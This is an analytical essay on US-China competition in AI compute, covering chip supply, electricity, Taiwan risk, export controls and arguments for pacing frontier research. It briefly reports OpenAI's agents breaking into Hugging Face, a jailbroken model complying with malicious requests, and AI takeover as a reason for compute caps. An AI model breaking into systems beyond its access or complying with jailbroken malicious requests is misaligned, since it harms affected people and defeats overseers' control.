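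Low and colleagues also looked at forecasting platforms and found the questions on Metaculus and at the RAND Forecasting Initiative useful but sensitive to wording, with little published reasoning behind the answers. A 2021 survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology had only seven experts and vague questions. Wording matters a great deal because a mere announcement of progress could count as success under a loosely worded question. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), for example, reported in October that China was promoting a breakthrough in EUV.

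Even working EUV machines would not bring parity by themselves. They could remove the roughly twofold disadvantage in transistor density, but Huawei would still need enough memory and packaging, and SMIC would have to learn a process that TSMC has used since 2019.

Limits on lithography could also slow the United States. Europe 2031 assumes about 700 EUV machines worldwide by 2031, enough in theory to make chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI capacity from 2026 onwards. If half of the machines' output went to AI, the limit would be 390 to 430 gigawatts, not far above the paper's forecast of 370. The American growth rate would then fall regardless of what China did.

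### Electricity

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, and plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, according to *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026). Partly for this reason, Elon Musk has predicted that China will eventually "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power. OpenAI, which wants faster approval for American power plants, warns of an "electron gap".

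American power supply is tight. *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the United States will be 47 gigawatts short of power by 2028, even after counting on-site gas turbines and restarted nuclear plants. It also reports that PJM, which runs the largest American regional grid, fell six gigawatts short of its reliability target in its latest capacity auction, the first such failure in its history. New transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight years to build.

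The 47-gigawatt shortage could substantially lower the ratio of American to Chinese compute, but the United States would still lead. Europe 2031's growth path and the AI Futures Project's shares would give the United States about 110 gigawatts of AI capacity in early 2028. If the whole shortage fell on AI data centres, both the American total and the ratio would be about two-fifths lower, with the ratio falling from 8 to 1 to about 5 to 1. American companies would build some of the missing data centres in other countries, where they could still use the chips.

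China doesn't have enough chips to use its surplus electricity. The 1.5 million Ascend chips that Huawei will make in 2026 draw about 2.3 gigawatts at 1,500 watts each, while China plans to add 300 gigawatts of generating capacity a year. Two-thirds of that planned growth is renewable, and wind and solar plants average well below full power, but even if all the new plants averaged a fifth of their capacity, they would supply 60 gigawatts, more than 25 times what a year's Ascends draw.

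China's electricity surplus makes inefficient chips easier for China to use. Zhang Ping'an, who heads Huawei's cloud business, has described the company's approach as trading space, bandwidth and energy for computing power, according to Geopolitechs. CloudMatrix is an example. Electricity could become a major Chinese advantage once the country makes enough chips, probably in the 2030s. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect energy to be a big obstacle for the United States in 2027 and 2028, but thinks a longer race would favour China.

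### A war or blockade around Taiwan

A Taiwan crisis could immediately stop most growth in American AI compute, since TSMC makes nearly every leading AI chip. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, argues that a war would probably destroy much of the island's chip production and disrupt China's factories less. China would gain little from capturing TSMC's plants, because much of the company's advantage comes from its engineers' knowledge.

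The ratio would still fall slowly. Suppose the United States got no new AI chips after the end of 2026, leaving it with about 37 million H100e, eight times the Institute for Progress's figure for China. If Huawei's output from Chinese memory rose to 15 million H100e a year by 2030, as in Epoch AI's optimistic case, China would have about 25 million by the end of that year and would catch up around the end of 2031. If Huawei's output stayed at 1 million a year, catching up would take more than 30 years. The calculation does not account for chips wearing out, production outside Taiwan, or any damage to Chinese industry.

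That last omission is important. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. The estimate traces all kinds of chips through the economy, so it measures economic damage and is only weak evidence about AI compute. But a country whose factories are short of ordinary chips, and perhaps under blockade, would struggle to expand its AI chip industry on schedule. The United States would suffer too. A 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association, cited by TechSpot, forecast an 11% fall in American output if Taiwanese chips were cut off.

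Export controls may affect the likelihood of such a crisis. The "silicon shield" is the idea that China won't attack Taiwan because it needs the island's chips, and Lawfare argues that the controls could be weakening this deterrent. If China can't buy TSMC's most advanced chips anyway, it has less to lose if production stops. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that China would still lose a great deal, because so many of its other industries depend on imported chips.

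### Do export controls slow China down or speed it up?

Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chip designers a protected market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors have since become "giants" (ABC News, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). By July 2026 domestic chips had more than half of the market (Li, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, 2026). Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that the rollout of Chinese chips seemed to accelerate as the controls tightened.

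The change may also be hard to reverse. Geopolitechs describes the argument that once Chinese developers have built their software around domestic chips, Nvidia won't win them back even if Washington lifts every restriction.

Investment also appears to be rising. Besi, the Dutch maker of bonding machines whose Chinese sales rose sharply in 2025, took a record €250 million of orders in the fourth quarter of that year, more than double the total a year earlier, though this includes orders from customers outside China. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, unveiled its own hybrid bonding machine in March 2026. Epoch AI calls the equipment makers' figures a noisy signal.

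The controls cost American companies sales as well. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, estimates that a complete break with China would cost American chip companies about $77 billion in sales in the first year, leaving them less to spend on research. But mainland Chinese companies gain only $9 billion in the same model. Most of the lost business goes to companies in South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan, which weakens the claim that restricting American sales mainly builds up Chinese competitors. However, the model covers the whole chip industry, and if China couldn't buy American AI chips, it would have few foreign alternatives to Huawei's.

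Supporters of the controls look at total compute instead of market share. A domestic share of more than half means less if the controls have kept the whole market small. McGuire argues that Huawei's weak output is evidence that the controls work. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have not stopped Huawei's progress but have made it much harder, slower and more expensive. China's push for self-sufficiency also began before the controls. Blablová and Rahman note that China's 2017 AI plan already named hardware as a weak point, and large state funds followed.

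The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe how China's industry would have developed without the controls. But the two sides are partly describing the effects of different rules. Restrictions on finished chips give Huawei customers it might otherwise lose to Nvidia, while restrictions on memory and chipmaking tools limit what it can make for them. Huawei already sells everything it produces, so additional demand can't raise its output much this year. That demand can fund factories that raise output later, if Huawei and its suppliers can get the machines.

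The slowing effect is therefore probably stronger for the next few years. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant numbers of its own AI chips in the early 2030s if the United States continues to enforce its controls weakly, but only in the late 2030s if it enforces them strictly and extends them to key equipment and components. It predicts that weak enforcement would leave the United States with a slight lead in 2027 and almost none by 2030, while strict enforcement could preserve a strong lead until 2035 or later. The prediction for weak enforcement now looks too favourable to China, given how far the compute ratio has shifted towards the United States.

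Looser export rules on finished chips would help Chinese developers quickly, but might not reduce Chinese investment in domestic chips. Beijing kept discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips after Washington approved H200 sales to China, so Huawei would probably keep much of its protected market.

The main proposal for tighter rules is the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that seeks to block the immersion DUV machines China can still import. It would give Chinese chipmakers a stronger reason to buy from Shanghai Aishengna, but at five machines a year, the company would take a long time to supply enough of them.

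## Whether a compute lead lets the leaders slow down

Most forecasts keep the United States well ahead in compute for the rest of the decade. Some researchers conclude that American laboratories could develop new models more slowly, for the sake of safety, without falling behind China. Whether they could depends on how much faster research goes with more compute. Chip supply also limits the laboratories' pace regardless of what China does, because they can't keep adding compute faster than the world makes chips.

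### The laboratories' share of world compute

OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. The combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta was probably under half.

The estimate is tentative, mainly because outsiders don't know how much of Google's and Meta's compute goes to frontier models. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and ads to show users. The number of chips in operation is also uncertain. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by then, but if installation takes three months, only about 16 million were running.

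Since other users have more than half of the compute, the top laboratories can outgrow the industry by taking a larger share. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% and keep up this difference in growth:

after 2.5 years: 20% × (4/3)^2.5 ≈ 41%

after 5 years: 20% × (4/3)^5 ≈ 84%

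Google, Meta and others want the same chips, so the laboratories would sooner reach the point where their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. For their compute to keep growing fourfold a year after that, spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double each year, even as compute gets cheaper. That spending would rise from about $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $4 trillion in 2029, or about 4% of the world's present output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

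Construction adds another delay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to finish, and that investors unsure of their returns will expand in steps, checking the revenue from each before starting the next. Progress would continue because chips and training methods would still improve, but the laboratories' fastest growth in compute will probably end within a few years regardless of what China does.

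### Forethought's argument for pacing

Calls for a slowdown grew during 2026. Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing the frontier", according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk also called for pacing.

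Parrack asks whether the United States can afford it. Pacing here means running research and development on frontier models below full speed, for example by capping the compute that goes into it, while still deploying finished models. Parrack takes the safety benefits for granted and considers only national security. The argument runs as follows:

- The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China.
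- As AI does more of the research, more compute means more researchers as well as more experiments. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally capable.
- Compute also determines how many copies of a finished model a country can run. With equally good models, the United States could put about nine times as many AI workers into its economy and armed forces.
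- The American lead in models is only a few months, and China could erase much of it by distilling models or stealing them. Giving up part of that lead therefore costs little compared with the advantage in compute.

Parrack adds that pacing might not delay laboratories, since OpenAI has already lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. That is possible, but one company's setbacks don't show that a slower pace would have prevented them. Pacing would also give laboratories time to protect their models from foreign spies, which seems a more certain benefit.

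Similar arguments appeared earlier. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes Heim's case about total compute. It predicted that China would match American models that year, but China did not. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also relied on a compute lead, which it put at ten to one.

The nine-to-one ratio fits other recent estimates. The figure of 3.5 for individual laboratories looks low, since the Institute for Progress estimates that the five largest American developers have about 10 times the compute of the five largest Chinese ones.

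The claim about AI workers is less certain than the ratio behind it. Parrack suggests that the United States could have several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker, but an attacker needs to find only one weak point in everything they defend. China would also have many AI workers, even if it had fewer than the United States. A million H800 chips could run 37 million copies of a model, given DeepSeek's reported 1,850 tokens per second per chip and an assumed 50 tokens per second per copy.

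### How far research speed depends on compute

A laboratory with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments at once. But researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, and the extra experiments tend to test less promising ideas. Research speed therefore rises more slowly than compute. Parrack's figures roughly fit a square-root rule:

research speed ∝ compute^α, with α ≈ 0.5

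AI systems that do research would raise α, because they run on chips too. Suppose ten times as many experiments double research speed, and ten times as many researchers double it again. A laboratory with ten times the chips and the same human staff would work twice as fast. If AI did all the research, it would also have ten times as many researchers and would work four times as fast.

The record so far suggests a weaker link between compute and research speed. If American research had been 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research since 2023, Chinese laboratories would have needed a year to match 6.3 months of American progress (12 ÷ 1.9), and their lag would have grown by almost six months a year. The measured lag has averaged seven months and hasn't grown steadily.

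One explanation is that AI has only recently begun to do much of the research, so Parrack's figure may describe the future better than the past. Another is that Chinese laboratories haven't had to make all the progress themselves. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning employees and the use of American models in research. Tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that decisions about pacing should depend on how the gap would change if American laboratories slowed down. China's progress would slow down too if much of it comes from American models.

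Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, but efficient methods can make up for some of that difference. Anthropic and CNAS (2025) both reply that discovering such methods takes many experiments, so a compute advantage should reinforce itself. Their argument is less convincing when a lab can copy a method instead of discovering it.

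The effect of compute is also hard to separate from the effect of people, because a compute lead attracts some of the researchers who produce the ideas. Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that Chinese researchers move to American laboratories partly because they get access to much more compute there.

### What a cap on research compute would do

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) makes the most concrete proposal for pacing AI. Companies would log what their chips are used for, classify each job by whether it helps make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent auditor checks them. They would then move compute from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers.

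In Larsen and Dean's example, a laboratory puts 64% of its compute into capabilities research. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use the time to set up more durable rules.

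Going from 64% to 15% would leave the laboratory with 23% of its earlier research compute. The effect on its speed depends on α:

| α | Speed advantage from 3.5 times the compute | Speed advantage from 10 times the compute | Speed that remains under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 70% |
| 0.5 (Parrack's figures) | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 48% |
| 0.75 | 2.6 times | 5.6 times | 34% |

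If research depends little on compute, the American advantage is worth less, but a cap also slows the laboratory less. Whether the capped laboratory would still be faster than a Chinese rival depends on the compute ratio between them. Suppose the rival also puts 64% of its compute into capabilities research and has no cap:

3.5 × 15% ÷ 64% ≈ 0.8

10 × 15% ÷ 64% ≈ 2.3

Under the cap, the American laboratory would have less research compute than its rival at Parrack's ratio of 3.5, but more than twice as much at a ratio of 10. The published estimates therefore don't settle whether the cap would end the American lead or preserve it. The second result may be closer to the truth, because Chinese laboratories have complained that serving customers takes most of their compute.

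### A six-month slowdown

Suppose American laboratories start seven months ahead and slow their research for six months. The table measures progress in months at the pre-slowdown American pace.

| American research | American progress | Chinese progress | Gap after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 6 | 6 | 7 months |
| Half speed | 3 | 6 | 4 months |
| Half speed, and China slows by a quarter because it has less to copy | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 months |
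| Half speed, and Chinese research runs at 1/1.9 of full American speed | 3 | 3.2 | 6.8 months |
| Complete stop | 0 | 6 | 1 month |

If Parrack's estimate of research speed already holds, American laboratories could work at half speed for six months and lose almost none of their lead. If the two sides still advance at the same rate, as they roughly have since 2023, the same slowdown would shorten the lead by three months. American laboratories would regain those three months only if they later moved faster than Chinese ones. At Parrack's speed ratio, that would take a little over six months.

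The usual backward-looking lag would not show the lost lead. After a complete six-month stop, the best Chinese model would match the level the Americans had passed a month before they stopped. The measured lag would still be seven months, that month plus the six months of the stop, although China could catch up a month later.

The compute ratio would hardly change, since pacing in Parrack's sense doesn't stop anyone from building data centres. Starting from 8 to 1, with American compute growing 2.2-fold a year and Chinese compute 1.9-fold, the ratio after six months would be:

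8 × (2.2 ÷ 1.9)^0.5 ≈ 8.6

If the slowdown also stopped all new American data centres, the compute lead would fall from 8 times to 5.8 times (8 ÷ 1.9^0.5). A short slowdown can therefore use up most of the lead in models while leaving most of the lead in compute. This supports Parrack's view that the compute lead is more durable than the model lead, but not the conclusion that the leaders would lose little by giving up the model lead.

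### Pooling, weaker controls and an accidental loss

Parrack considers three ways in which the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies keep theirs apart. Parrack treats nine to one as something of a floor even if China moves heavily into research. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the American advantage in the compute left for deployment would grow to 17 to 1:

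(9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 17

Parrack also says that each American laboratory could match China's research with a small fraction of its own compute. That holds if China's research is spread over several laboratories. But suppose a single Chinese project used half of the 4.6 million H100e available to Chinese developers, or 2.3 million. OpenAI's estimated 1.8 million B300s come to about 4.5 million H100e, so it would need about half of its compute to match that project.

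Pooling China's compute would be difficult, however, because it consists of several incompatible kinds of chip at many sites, including foreign data centres that Beijing can't take over. The project would also have to take chips away from ByteDance's and Alibaba's customers.

Export controls could also fail during a slowdown. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, places American policy between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and considers a middle path more likely than either. Selling China three million H200s, as in McGuire's example, would raise its compute by about 65% and reduce a 9 to 1 American lead to about 5.5 to 1. Parrack argues that the United States can work to reduce the strategic risks of pacing, which here would mean keeping the controls in place throughout the slowdown.

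Finally, the United States might lose its lead by accident. As a safeguard, American laboratories could set their research compute at twice China's instead of matching it, and keep the rest for safety, security and deployment. By the square-root rule, their research would then be about 1.4 times as fast as China's.

To slow down safely, American laboratories would need to know how much compute China uses. Estimates of the compute available to Chinese developers range from 2.8 million to 4.6 million H100e. If American laboratories aimed for twice the lower figure and the higher one was correct, they would have only 1.2 times as much as China. To be safe, the United States would need either a larger margin or much better information about Chinese laboratories.

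### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic wants the United States to widen its lead first. Its *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls, acts against distillation and promotes American AI abroad, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028.

In the other future, Washington leaves the rules as they are or loosens them. Chinese models stay within a few months of American ones, and China makes up for the remaining difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba also build data centres around the world with Chinese-made chips, which they can spare because data centres in China use American ones.

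Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies. It competes with Chinese developers, has accused them of distilling its models and would gain from American support for AI exports. The two futures it describes leave out some plausible ones, such as one in which China keeps up mainly through its own research.

The longer lead is nevertheless consistent with the compute figures. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's compute. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the lag formula gives a lag of 24 months from compute alone. The lag falls to about 12.5 months if better methods also triple efficiency every year and reach China immediately. But the formula has predicted longer lags than analysts have measured. The November rule on remote access addressed one of the gaps Anthropic described, so its effect on Chinese models will be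 an early test of tighter controls.

Anthropic also argues that a close race discourages safety work, because companies feel pressure to release models quickly and governments hesitate to regulate. On this view, a longer lead makes it easier to be cautious. In September Amodei called for pacing AI development, while still warning against a Chinese lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but sees a contradiction. Bauschard asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances, we should assume that the country that builds it will still control it.

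### The case against slowing down alone

Opponents of a slowdown think the lead in models is too small to allow one. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a column for The Washington Post, relies on the same idea of self-improving AI as Parrack but reaches the opposite conclusion. In the Cold War, the United States could close a missile gap by building more missiles. If each generation of AI helps build the next, a country that falls behind may never catch up, because its rival's tools improve faster. Thiessen quotes the president of Anduril, a defence company that sells AI-driven systems and so has a commercial interest in the debate.

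A compute lead gives a laboratory that slows down some protection against being overtaken. Under the square-root rule, a laboratory with ten times a rival's compute does research 3.2 times as fast if their models are equally good. A Chinese rival with a better model could do research faster only if that model made research more than 3.2 times as productive. With Parrack's smaller lead of 3.5 times, the threshold is 1.9. Nobody knows whether a model a few months ahead could raise productivity that much, and the risk grows as AI takes over more of the research.

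The effect of a pause also depends on the starting gap. The smallest lag Epoch AI has measured since 2023 is four months. If the United States stopped completely for six months with that lead, China would end up two months ahead if it kept its usual pace. A shorter pause is much safer. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that the United States could slow down for a month without risking its lead, and that the early phases need agreement only among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

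Chinese models could also take the place of American ones. Moonshot posted Kimi K3's parameters in July for anyone to use, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Anthropic cites CAISI's finding that an earlier DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. If Chinese developers kept advancing, an American slowdown would delay American research more than it delayed the spread of dangerous capabilities.

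The commercial risk is smaller under a cap on research than under a pause in releases. In Larsen and Dean's example of reallocation, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. American companies could then offer more use of their existing models at lower prices, which would make it harder for Chinese companies to take their customers. Lower prices and greater supply would stop working if Chinese models became clearly better.

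How much the United States needs China's cooperation depends on how one judges these risks. *America First*, an online essay from the summer of 2026, points out that the need for coordination rests on the belief that China might otherwise overtake the United States. Hal Brands, in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), accepts that a slowdown is possible but says Washington must also make a serious effort to ensure that China restrains itself in return.

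*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will refuse any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that to get a mutual deal, the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress. This conflicts with Anthropic's view that talks on safety go best when the American lead is large. A large lead gives the United States more to bargain with, but it also gives China more reason to fear a deal that locks in the gap.

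*How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) argues that neither country is ready to slow down, but that the two still have plenty to discuss. Verification would be one useful subject. Audited reports on research compute could show each country whether the other was keeping to a limit, but only if auditors could also find any chips a laboratory left out of its report.
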